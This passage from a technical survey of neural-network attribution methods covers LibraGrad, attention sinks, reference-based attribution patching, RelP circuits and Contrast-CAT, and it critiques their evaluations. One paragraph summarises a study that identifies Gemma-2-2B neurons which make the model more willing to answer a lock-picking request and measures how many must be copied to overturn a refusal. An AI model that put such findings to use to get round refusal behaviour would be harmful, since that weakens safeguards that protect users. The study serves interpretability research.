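*LibraGrad* attributed the weakness of gradient-based maps to unbalanced gradients rather than constant activations. In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs (functions that set negative values to zero), the gradient×input scores of the inputs and biases add up exactly to the output. Multiplication and division break this rule in opposite directions. For 3 × 4, each factor scores 12, so the total is 24, twice the product. For 3 ÷ 4, the scores are 0.75 and −0.75, so the total is zero.

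LibraGrad changes the derivatives without changing the model's output. It holds attention weights, normalisation divisors and the gating part of functions such as SiLU constant, and halves the gradient where two branches are multiplied together.

Mehri and colleagues tested this by deleting image patches in order of their scores. Their measure is higher if the model loses accuracy sooner. Random scores averaged 25.4 over seven image transformers. The corrections raised gradient×input from 30.7 to 45.1 and FullGrad+, which sums gradient×input from every layer and every bias, from 40.6 to 64.2.

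They also removed the corrections one at a time on the image transformer EVA2-S.

| Corrections applied to FullGrad+ | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except LayerNorm and attention | 61.2 |
| None | 48.0 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm is the most important factor. But correcting attention without LayerNorm gave a lower score (49.9) than correcting neither (61.2), so the corrections interact and the drop of 21.8 points does not measure the effect of LayerNorm alone. The experiments also did not separate $g\,m$ from $g\,d$. A better deletion score means that the corrected map ranks patches better, but not that constant activations take a smaller share of it.

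Ali and colleagues proposed holding the divisor fixed for LRP in 2022, and Arras and colleagues credit them for it. In 2025, Jafari and colleagues applied a very similar set of rules, called relevance patching (RelP), to language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares gradient×input, RelP and AttnLRP, and also tries a softmax rule that conserves relevance.

*Revisiting LRP* scores a token's position separately from its content in every layer to account for the relevance due to position. Earlier LRP methods left this relevance out, which violated conservation in models that add position embeddings at the input.

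### How much the start token receives

Among methods that fix the divisor, how they treat attention seems to affect how much relevance reaches the start token. A sink receives relevance through its value vector, and AttnLRP sends only half as much this way as methods that fix the attention weights.

Arras and colleagues show maps for five sentences in Llama-3.2-1B. ALTI-Logit, a method that holds both the divisor and the attention weights constant, gave high scores to the verb's subject but also to the start token. AttnLRP's maps were sparser and more focused on the subject. The Mount Everest example from Achtibat and colleagues is consistent with these results. However, these are only a few selected texts, and ALTI-Logit, unlike AttnLRP, also does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward networks.

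Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *ADAG*, a system that traces which neurons contribute to an output and then describes them automatically. They chose 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From the first 128 tokens of each of 1,000 web documents, they found the 20 passages that activated each neuron most, and computed how much of the activation came from each token. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the start token. They suggest this is related to attention sinks, because neurons in those layers depend on attention for information from distant tokens.

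The start token's activations are identical in every prompt, so $d$ is zero and the whole score is $g\,m$. The ADAG measurement is therefore direct evidence that the constant part can outweigh everything else in a map. However, the measurement covers only maps of what activates a neuron, and the constant part's share could be different in a map of an output logit.

Arora and colleagues left the start token out of all their other analyses. In the remaining scores, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, and later layers relied increasingly on more distant text. This pattern would have been hard to see in a map dominated by the start token.

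### Why high-norm patches can have small gradients

Some gradient-based maps do not show the high-norm patches that stand out in attention maps. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for models that describe images in words. For each generated word, the method computes the derivative of the word's logit with respect to the attention weights in every layer. It then adds up the derivatives for each patch, giving more weight to heads that respond more strongly to the image than to the text.

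In Bousselham and colleagues' examples, raw attention maps have bright spots in background areas, while the DEX-AR maps do not. They explain that the gradients at these patches are negligible for the predicted word. They support this with side-by-side pictures but do not measure the gradients. Their numerical tests evaluate the method as a whole. On LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR maps overlapped with the objects in an image better than maps that multiply attention by its gradient (36.3% against 24.2%). This comparison does not isolate the effect of high-norm patches, because DEX-AR also filters the attention heads.

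The explanation is plausible because the derivative with respect to an attention weight measures how much slightly more attention to the patch would add to the logit. If the patch's value vector has almost no effect on the logit, the derivative is small even when the patch already receives most of the attention. DEX-AR does not multiply the derivative by the attention weight, so a large constant weight cannot inflate the score.

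The derivative alone measures sensitivity, not how much a token contributed. In the three-token example, the derivatives are 0.05 and 1.0 at every token, so "slow" and "film" would get the same scores.

A negligible gradient also does not mean that the model does not need the patch. In the vector (7, 1), the derivative of the first normalised coordinate with respect to the 7 is only 0.004, but replacing the 7 with zero changes that coordinate from 1.4 to 0. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, not changes as large as those in the experiments that zeroed massive activations.

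### Leaving out a token or a neuron

Excluding the start token from a map, as ADAG does, requires no second input and no extra computation. In the three-token example, it raises the share of "slow" from 28% to 93%.

Excluding the first score also makes maps easier to compare. ADAG groups neurons by the cosine similarity of their maps, which measures how closely the patterns of two sets of scores match. For example, a map with scores of 5.00, 0.15 and 2.05 and another with scores of 5.00, 2.05 and 0.15 have a similarity of 0.88 because they share the large first score, even though their remaining scores are highest for different words. Excluding the first score lowers the similarity to 0.15.

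Some evidence suggests that little of interest is lost. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention the first token receives in each head of three models, then disabled heads one at a time and tested the models on a multiple-choice exam. In deeper layers, disabling the heads that attended most to the first token tended to affect exam scores least. ADAG found that the start token dominates in these same layers, although a head's effect on exam answers is not the same as its effect on a neuron.

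After exclusion, the remaining scores no longer add up to the target. In the example, they add up to 2.20 while the logit is 7.20, so a reader who does not know about the exclusion would misjudge how much of the output the two words account for. Exclusion also leaves the constant part in place at all other tokens, so $C$ still supplies a third of the score for "film".

A fixed rule may also exclude the wrong token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the token at position 16. A sink still formed at the start token's new position, but the first position, which now held an ordinary token, kept one too. In Llama-2-7B, the first position's sink score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. Barbero and colleagues similarly found that models trained without a start token form a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first.

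In such a model, excluding a token can remove real evidence. If the example had no start token and the review began with "Slow", that word would have $C=100$, $S=2$ and a score of 7.00. Excluding it would remove both the 5.00 that is the same for every review and the 2.00 that is evidence of this review being negative. LLaMA2-7B also has a constant activation at the first period or newline, so the list of tokens to exclude has to be specific to the model and the text.

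Excluding the start token from an attribution map also hides a token that the model depends on. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from a model trained with it, the sink disappeared and performance fell sharply. A map without the token doesn't show this dependence, nor does it show when other tokens in a text attend to the start token unusually strongly.

Sinks that form later in the input are riskier to exclude than a start token in first place, which cannot contain information about the text after it in a model that reads from left to right. *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of research on models that combine images and text, cites work arguing that a sink contains structured, global information that influences the output. The high-norm patches in DINOv2 show that a sink on an image patch can contain information about the whole image, so excluding it could remove that information.

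Similar considerations apply to neurons. The developers of ADAG had earlier filtered 12 always-active neurons out of their circuits, which removes each neuron's entire score, both $g\,m$ and $g\,d$. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 10 and reaches 14 on one text, with a derivative of 0.5. Its score is 7, of which 5 comes from the average and 2 from its response to this text. Filtering out the neuron discards all 7, while subtracting its average activation keeps the 2.

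## Subtracting the activations of a second input

Subtracting a neuron's average is a special case of a more general method. One runs the model on a second input $x'$, the reference, and scores each activation by its difference from the reference:

$$g\,a(x)\;\longrightarrow\;g\,\bigl(a(x)-a(x')\bigr)$$

The derivative $g$ still comes from the original input $x$. If $a(x)=m+d$ and $a(x')=m+d'$, the average $m$ cancels and the score becomes $g\,(d-d')$. The method doesn't require knowing beforehand which activations are constant or where the sinks are. However, everything else the two inputs share also cancels, and the second input's deviation $d'$ enters the score with a minus sign.

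### What the subtraction does to the example

In the three-token review, the start token received 69% of the score and "slow" only 28%. Suppose the reference is "film good", where $C$ is 98, 1 and 1 at the three tokens and $S$ is 0, 0.1 and 0. The table compares the resulting scores with those from three other references. The average reference is taken over many reviews with different words, so $C$ is 100, 1 and 1 and $S$ is 0 at all three tokens. The review "plot slow" has the same values as "film good" except that $S$ is 2 at the last token.

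| Reference | start | "film" | "slow" | Share of "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.00 | 0.15 | 2.05 | 28% |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 95% |
| "film good" | 0.10 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 95% |
| "plot slow" | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

With "film good" as the reference, the scores add up to 2.10, the difference between the two reviews' logits (7.20 and 5.10). The start token still scores 0.10 because massive activations vary slightly between inputs in models whose first token is an ordinary word. In a left-to-right model with a fixed start-of-sequence token, that score would be exactly zero.

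The artifact returns when the reference is "plot slow". Both reviews contain "slow", so its evidence cancels, leaving only the start token's 0.10. A heatmap that scales its colours to the highest score would show the start token at full intensity. A reader could spot the problem from the sum of the scores, since 0.10 is tiny compared with the logit of 7.20, but many heatmaps do not show the sum.

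A reference with strong evidence of its own contributes to the score. If its last word were "great", with $S=-2$, the score of "slow" would rise to 4.00, half from the word "slow" and half from the absence of "great".

The subtraction also requires the two inputs to match position by position. LLaMA2-7B has a massive activation at the first period, so suppose $C$ is 100 at the period and 1 at ordinary words. If the review has its period at the fourth token and the reference has its own at the fifth, the subtraction doesn't remove the review's artifact but leaves two large ones, with scores of +4.95 at the fourth token and −4.95 at the fifth.

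### Why the scores approximate a change in the output

Activation patching directly measures what an activation contributes to the difference between two inputs. It runs the model on one input, replaces a single activation with its value from the other, and records how much the output changes. Each activation needs its own run, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

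Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster approximation that treats the patch as a small change and the model as linear around the current input. If $f(a)$ is the target as a function of one activation, with everything else fixed, then

$$f(a(x))-f(a(x'))\approx g\,\bigl(a(x)-a(x')\bigr)$$

The score therefore estimates how much the target would fall if the activation were replaced with its value from the reference. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every activation. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

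Adding the scores within one layer estimates the effect of patching all of those activations together, but this doesn't work across layers. An activation in layer 8 partly depends on those in layer 7, so adding their scores would count the same effect twice.

Nanda's main example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The other prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Comparing the two can show where the model tracks who gave the bag, but not how it determines that a name should come next, because both prompts require one. Nanda notes that this is intentional. The comparison cancels constant activations along with any computation the prompts share. Attribution patching was designed to locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, not to clean attribution maps.

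In a left-to-right model, all activations before the first changed word are identical in both runs, so they score exactly zero. Each embedding vector depends only on its own token, so at the embeddings only the changed words can have nonzero scores, however the model uses the other words. A minimally edited reference is therefore informative about activations inside the network but adds almost no information about which input words mattered.

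The linear approximation can also fail. Nanda found it decent for small parts of the model, such as the output of one attention head, and poor for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error. For a change $\delta$ in the activation, its leading term is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the target. They found that the error comes mostly from nonlinearities later in the network, not from the patched component itself.

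Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real patching for the five components with the largest effects in each task. They expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, as in the "John and Mary" prompt | 19.8% | 16.5% |
| Comparing two numbers | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 51.7% |

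Such errors can hide an important component. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th in the estimates, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-order term reduced the error by 72–90% for attention heads but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after their nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang say the gain for these neurons is small because the target is nearly linear in their activations.

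The leading error term is also a reason to avoid a zero reference for massive activations, because it grows with the square of the distance to the reference. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, so its values on two texts typically differ by about 200. The squared distance is therefore about 160 times smaller with another text as the reference than with zero.

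### Counterfactual, average or zero

A minimally edited counterfactual gives the most specific comparison because it isolates one difference, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Its positions align with those of the original input, so constant activations cancel. But someone has to know which alternative to compare and be able to write it, and many behaviours in ordinary text have no obvious minimal edit. Contrast-CAT avoids the need to write a counterfactual by taking its second text from a library of references.

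Subtracting an average over a dataset needs no counterfactual and leaves $g\,d$, the term for the deviation from normal. This keeps more of the input's content than subtracting a close counterfactual does. For example, it leaves "film" with 0.10. But the average must be specific to a position or type of token. The mean of $C$ over all three tokens of the review is 34, and subtracting it everywhere would leave the start token with 3.30 and give "film" and "slow" −1.65 each from $C$. An average may also be a state the model never produces, for example when a neuron is either strongly positive or strongly negative.

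A zero baseline requires neither a second text nor a dataset, but it keeps the whole constant part $g\,m$. This may be useful for finding what the model cannot work without.

Some direct evidence favours a counterfactual over an average as the reference. *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, supplies one fixed counterfactual per sample to keep evaluations consistent, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Arora and colleagues list results on Llama 3.1 for attribution patching applied to the connections between attention heads and MLPs. The score measures how far the selected part of the model is from reproducing the full model's behaviour, averaged over selections of different sizes, so lower is better. Random selection scored 0.74, while attribution patching scored 0.15 with the average as reference and 0.08 with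 the counterfactual.

The advantage was larger on easy science questions, where the counterfactual scored 0.11 and the average 0.28, than on harder ones, where the scores were 0.18 and 0.20. The benchmark also replaces everything outside the selection with activations from the same counterfactual. It therefore measures what the counterfactual scores estimate, which probably favors them over scores based on an average.

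### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but changes the derivative. For an activation $v$ and a target $m$, its score is

$$\mathrm{RelP}_v(x;x')=\bigl(v(x)-v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial\,m(M_{\text{replacement}},x)}{\partial v(x)}$$

The replacement model $M_{\text{replacement}}$ computes the same outputs as the original. Its backward pass follows much the same rules as LibraGrad. It treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and SiLU's gating factor as constants, and halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two branches. Arora and colleagues prove that, under these rules, RelP scores sum to the output when the reference is zero.

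The proof does not apply to a nonzero reference. For the product 3 × 4 and a reference of 1 × 4, the true difference is 8. The ordinary derivative gives 4 × 2 = 8, while the halved one gives 4. Holding the attention weights constant can also leave part of the true difference out of the attribution. If later tokens attend twice as strongly to the start token in one text as in the other, the output may change a lot, but the start token's activations are the same in both texts and the change in attention receives no score.

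RelP nevertheless approximates activation patching much better than attribution patching does in practice. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *RelP*, using 100 pairs of prompts like "John and Mary" in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the results of real activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP was better across the models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

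Both methods subtract the same reference, so the improvement comes entirely from the derivative. Attribution patching already cancels activations that are the same for both prompts, but its scores were still useless for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Removing constant activations is therefore not enough to make the scores accurate.

### Finding the neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons to test whether a small set of them can account for a behaviour as well as the features of sparse autoencoders can. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations with only a few active features at a time. The main experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark on subject-verb agreement.

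Each example is the beginning of a sentence, paired with a counterfactual in which the subject's number changes. For instance, "The parents", which takes "are", is paired with "The parent", which takes "is". The benchmark has four sentence types, including some with other nouns between the subject and verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Each type has 300 pairs for finding the neurons and 40 other pairs for testing them. The target is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

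They scored every neuron at every token position separately, averaged the scores over the 300 training pairs, and took the $k$ highest as the circuit $C$. To test it, they set all neurons outside the circuit to their average activation over a dataset and measured the target again. Two numbers summarise the result:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{Completeness}(C)=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

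Here $m(M)$ is the average target in the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with all neurons set to their averages, $m(C)$ is its value when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\overline C)$ is its value when everything except the circuit works normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 4.0, and that this falls to 0.5 when all neurons are set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives 0.7, completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.06. Circuit faithfulness is narrower than the faithfulness of an attribution map, because it tests only whether the selected set is sufficient, not whether each score has the right size.

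With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures. Integrated gradients, which averaged ten backward passes along the path from the counterfactual to the original activation, needed more neurons. With RelP, neurons also matched sparse autoencoder features. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

### The same task without a second input

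Arora and colleagues then repeated the search without the counterfactual sentences, replacing the activation difference with the activation itself. This is equivalent to using a reference of zero. Counterfactual pairs are easy to generate from a template but rarely exist for behaviour in real text.

| | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Counterfactual sentence | Zero |
| Target | Correct verb minus other form | Correct verb minus other form |
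| Test | Neurons outside the circuit set to their averages | Same |
| RelP compared with integrated gradients | Fewer neurons needed | Fewer neurons needed |
| Result for RelP on neurons | Nearly perfect with about 200 neurons | Good, shown as curves without a stated neuron count |

The unpaired results limit the case for subtracting a second input. A zero reference did not fail on this task, though it should have if constant activations regularly pushed relevant neurons out of the ranking. Setting the excluded neurons to zero instead of their averages gave the same ordering of methods.

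The agreement test is not very sensitive to constant activations, though. Setting a constant neuron to its average changes nothing, so including or excluding it doesn't affect a circuit's faithfulness. A few such neurons only take up places in the ranking, and ten wasted places matter little in a circuit of several hundred. The target probably also makes the test less sensitive, since the difference between two verb forms cancels anything that raises both equally, whichever reference is used.

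Other experiments in the same paper suggest that constant neurons do appear when neither the reference nor the target removes them. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues used a zero reference and the sum of the five highest logits as the target. They kept all neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. They found the 12 always-active neurons in this setting, using the instruction-tuned version of the model.

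None of these 12 is among the top neurons the paper lists for one type of agreement sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". That list comes from paired data and was not filtered. Many of the neurons on it are clearly related to grammar. For example, one in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 responds to positions just before a form of "be".

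We would expect this contrast if subtracting the counterfactual removes constant neurons, but other differences could also explain it, since the list used integrated gradients, a different target and the base model. A direct test would score the same sentences and target with both references, then count the always-active neurons in each ranking.

### A small study of Gemma-2-2B

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, makes the claim about constant neurons more explicitly. It ranks the 239,616 neurons of Gemma-2-2B by the difference in their activations between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient. The author argues that this seems to filter out neurons that strongly influence the output but do not change with the context, and to leave those involved in the specific change between the prompts.

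The first part follows from the formula, since a neuron with the same activation in both prompts scores zero. Determining whether such neurons would otherwise have dominated requires measurement, and the study did not compare how many context-invariant neurons the two rankings contain.

The prompt in the main experiment was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the reference replaced Dallas with San Francisco. The score estimated how much each neuron would raise the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Austin" if it took its value from the San Francisco prompt. In layer 19, neuron 270 stood out at the last token because its activation difference and gradient were both large.

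According to the study's summary, patching this single neuron raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from almost zero to 15.4%. But the detailed account describes a patch at several token positions, in which neuron 270 made up about 70–80% of the predicted effect. The result is therefore evidence that this neuron has a strong influence, but not that it raised the logit by 5.7 on its own. The linear estimate for the whole patch was 7.70, about 35% too high. "Austin" remained slightly ahead of "Sacramento" after the patch.

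A second experiment compared a direct request for lock-picking instructions with the same request after a conversation that made the model more willing to answer. Copying the activations of the 100 highest-ranked neurons into the direct request raised the logit of the more compliant first word, relative to the original one, by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. Random neurons are a weak baseline, because a ranking by estimated effect should beat random choice even if constant neurons were not a problem. Ranking by activation times gradient would have been a more informative control.

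The top 100 neurons were also active on slightly more tokens than the average neuron (12.1% against 9.5%), so the ranking did not favour less frequently active neurons. Even if a neuron is active on more tokens than most, its activation can still differ strongly between two prompts at the relevant token.

The author acknowledges that the work covers only one base model and a few hand-written types of prompt, and that its focus on the last token probably overstates how well the method generalises. The linear estimates also become too high when many neurons change at once. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, copying 1,000 neurons shifted the logit difference by 5.56, far short of the 14.38 needed to change the model's first word from a refusal.

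## Contrast-CAT and its library of reference texts

Contrast-CAT's references are texts from the classifier's training data that the model confidently assigns to another class. Han and colleagues built the method to remove class-irrelevant features, not constant activations in particular, and tested it on text classifiers.

### One map from one reference

Contrast-CAT modifies a method from 2022 that Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, based on Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of an image network by the gradient of a class score. For each token and layer, AttCAT multiplies the activation by its gradient and by an attention weight, then adds up the layers. Contrast-CAT replaces the activation with a difference:

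$$I_R(x)_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\hat\alpha_i^{\ell}\sum_j\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_{i,j}^{\ell}}\left(A_{i,j}^{\ell}-R_{i,j}^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, and $A_{i,j}^{\ell}$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. $R_{i,j}^{\ell}$ is the same coordinate at the same position in the reference text.

The gradient weights coordinates by how strongly they affect the class score, and the subtraction cancels what the two texts have in common at that position. The factor $\hat\alpha_i^{\ell}$ is the averaged attention of token $i$ in that layer, so tokens that the model attends to more get higher scores. If a token is an attention sink, this factor also magnifies any part of its score that remains after the subtraction.

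The outer sum covers all 12 layers of BERT-base. Han and colleagues found that using every layer instead of only the penultimate one raised their main deletion score by a factor of 1.52. This may be because word scores shrink in the deeper layers, as they do in a heatmap from Qiang and colleagues for "I do not like this movie". The scores are zero in the last layer because a BERT classifier computes its output from the final vector of a special token at the start, so the final vectors of the words do not affect it.

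Because the sum runs across layers, it counts some effects more than once. The scores can rank a text's tokens, but they do not add up to the text's logit or to the difference between two logits.

### From 30 maps to one

A text qualifies as a reference if the model gives the target class a score below 0.001. The model labels "It is very slow" negative, and the references for it include "Exhilarating, funny and fun." Han and colleagues store the activations of 30 references for each class. The gradients and attention weights come from the input alone, so one backward pass is enough for all 30 maps.

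Contrast-CAT then tests each map by removing the input's tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score, and recording how far the probability of the target class falls. It keeps only the maps whose average fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean, and averages them. If the average falls followed a normal distribution, about five of 30 maps would pass, which matches the number of references the supplement lists for "It is very slow."

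Because each map is linear in its reference, averaging the maps is the same as averaging the references first:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{R\in M}I_R(x)_i=I_{\bar R}(x)_i$$

where $M$ is the set of references that pass the filter and $\bar R$ is their average at each position and layer. Contrast-CAT is therefore a form of average subtraction, with an average over a few texts from outside the target class. Without the filter, the average would be the same for every input with the same target class. The filter makes it depend on the input.

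The choice of the 30 texts seems to matter little. On SST2, a collection of short film reviews, the fixed library had a deletion score of 0.654, while fresh random draws of 30 qualifying texts averaged 0.647. Using the fixed library took 2.1 seconds per text, compared with 4.8 seconds for fresh draws and 22.7 seconds for TIS, a competing method that masks groups of tokens and measures how the output changes.

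### Comparing "slow" with "whole"

The formula matches tokens by position, not by meaning. For example, one of the five references for "It is very slow." is "It is a whole lot of fun". The first two words are the same, but after that the subtraction pairs "very" with "a", "slow" with "whole", and the period with "lot".

Comparing "slow" with "whole" is less arbitrary than it looks, because BERT uses context from both directions. The vector at "whole" can contain information about the enthusiastic sentence around it, so the difference at "slow" may still reflect the contrast in sentiment.

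Matching by position also cancels the part of the activations that depends only on position. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found outlier coordinates in every layer of BERT-base and traced them to the positional embeddings. Only the first positional embedding has such an outlier.

Periods that fall at different positions remain a problem even when five references are averaged. If only one of the five has a period where the input has one, the subtraction removes just a fifth of a constant activation at the period.

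### Results on sentiment classifiers

Han and colleagues tested BERT-base on reviews from Amazon, Yelp, SST2 and IMDB. They used 2,000 random test texts from each dataset except SST2, whose smaller test set they used in full. They compared Contrast-CAT with 11 methods. Five use attention weights or their gradients, three use LRP, and three, including AttCAT and TIS, use activations.

The main score in the Contrast-CAT paper is AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scored tokens are removed. The paper summarises it over removals of 10% to 90% of the tokens.

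| Dataset | Runner-up | Runner-up's AOPC | Contrast-CAT's AOPC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | TIS | 0.560 | 0.703 | 1.26 |
| Yelp | TIS | 0.494 | 0.687 | 1.39 |
| SST2 | TIS | 0.463 | 0.654 | 1.41 |
| IMDB | AttCAT | 0.644 | 0.738 | 1.15 |

The four ratios average 1.30. On log-odds, which uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, the average gain was a factor of 2.25. Han and colleagues also ran a test that removed the lowest-scored tokens first, so a smaller effect was better. The gains there were a factor of 1.34 on AOPC and 1.03 on log-odds.

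The figure of 2.25 is hard to interpret. Log-odds should be negative when removing tokens lowers the probability, and Qiang and colleagues report negative values, such as −2.332 for AttCAT on Amazon. Han and colleagues report 0.292 for the same method and dataset, so they must have rescaled the values. A ratio of rescaled values depends on where zero falls on the new scale.

The AOPC results are a safer guide than the log-odds, which also behave oddly when the limit for choosing references changes. Raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered AOPC only from 0.696 to 0.651, still well above AttCAT's average of 0.526. But it raised log-odds from 0.127 to 0.448, which is worse than AttCAT's 0.302.

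The supplement repeats the comparison on four other models, with fewer competing methods. When the highest-scored tokens were removed first, Contrast-CAT's average AOPC gain over the runner-up on the same four datasets was 1.31 times for DistilBERT, 1.61 for RoBERTa, 2.78 for GPT-2 and 1.74 for Llama-2 7B. Contrast-CAT also led on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, scoring 0.434 against 0.354 for TIS on BERT-base.

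The largest of these gains is partly due to weak baselines. TIS does not work on GPT-2 or Llama-2, and AttCAT performed very poorly on GPT-2. On IMDB, removing the tokens AttCAT scored highest lowered the probability by 0.043, while removing those it scored lowest lowered it by 0.679, so its ranking was nearly reversed.

On Llama-2 with Amazon reviews, raw attention weights were better than Contrast-CAT at identifying unimportant tokens (an AOPC of 0.217 against 0.233, where lower is better).

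### Random and same-class references

As a control, Han and colleagues replaced the chosen references with random training texts or with texts from the target class. The table shows AOPC on BERT-base with the highest-scored tokens removed first.

| References | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttCAT) | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| Random | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.433 | 0.634 |
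| Same class | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.124 |
| Other class | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Same-class references did much worse than no reference at all. Removing the tokens that these maps scored highest lowered the probability by 0.129 on average, about as little as removing the tokens that AttCAT scored lowest (0.116). The input "It is very slow." and the reference "Excruciatingly unfunny and pitifully unromantic" show how this happens. The reference is more strongly negative, so the difference between the two can make evidence for the negative class look like evidence against it.

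Splitting the difference into two parts explains the order of the results. If $m$ is the average activation at a position over texts of both classes, then

$$A-\bar R=(A-m)+(m-\bar R)$$

The first term is what would remain after subtracting an overall average. The second does not depend on the input once the references are fixed, and it points from the reference class towards the average. It is roughly zero with random references, and its sign reverses with same-class references. The map multiplies this term by the gradient, so a token with ordinary activations can still score highly because the output is sensitive to class-related coordinates at that token.

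The control shows that the class of the references matters a great deal. Han and colleagues describe the random version as a replacement for the whole selection procedure, so the random maps probably did not go through the filter. The control therefore does not cleanly separate the effect of class from the effect of the filter.

### How much of the gain comes from the filter

The filter tests each map by deleting its highest-scored tokens, and keeps the maps that do best. The main evaluation then deletes the highest-scored tokens of the same text and measures the same model's response. In effect, Contrast-CAT selects from 30 maps using a test very close to the evaluation itself, while AttCAT produces only one map.

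An ablation in the supplement shows how much this matters. The table also includes CAT, which is AttCAT without attention weights, and reports the average AOPC over the four sentiment datasets.

| Method | References | Attention weights | Filter | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | None | No | No | 0.502 |
| Contrast-CAT | Apparently one | No | No | 0.456 |
| Contrast-CAT | 30 | No | No | 0.506 |
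| AttCAT | None | Yes | No | 0.526 |
| Contrast-CAT | 30 | Yes | No | 0.556 |
| Contrast-CAT | 30 | Yes | Yes | 0.696 |

Subtracting 30 references raised the score by only 0.004 without attention weights and by 0.030 with them. The filter added 0.140. Without it, Contrast-CAT's lead over TIS, which averaged 0.534, would fall from 30% to about 4%.

Loosening the filter had a similar effect. When Han and colleagues kept all maps no more than one standard deviation below the mean, the average score fell to 0.577 and the Amazon score was 0.557, just below the 0.560 of TIS.

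The gain when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first is somewhat better evidence, because the filter does not test for it directly. But the filter may still contribute to this gain, since a ranking that moves influential tokens to the top also keeps them away from the bottom. The ablation does not cover this setting.

A map selected by deletion is not necessarily a bad one. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) went further and searched directly for the word ranking with the best deletion and insertion scores. On a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, this search achieved an average fall in probability of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the five existing methods tested.

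They also checked for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it, and found little sign of it. With their rankings, removing an average of 25.2% of the words changed the model's decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Their rankings were also mostly accurate on texts with planted words whose importance was known.

These results support deletion-based selection but weaken the argument for subtracting references. If a search can score this well without gradients, activations or references, a high deletion score is not evidence that the subtraction removed anything harmful.

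Optimising for such a score can also go wrong. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) optimised maps for image models so that adding pixels to a blank image would restore the prediction as quickly as possible. On ResNet50, these maps scored 0.849, while the best existing method scored 0.566.

Zhang and McMillan then disabled the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. The optimised maps kept 82% of their score, compared with 38% to 46% for the other methods, so much of the recovered prediction came from features that the model had not used for the original image. Choosing about five of 30 maps gives far less freedom to exploit such features than adjusting a mask pixel by pixel, so the problem is probably milder in Contrast-CAT. A fairer comparison would produce 30 slightly different AttCAT maps for each text, for example by adding noise, and pass them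 through the same filter.

### Class-irrelevant features or constant activations

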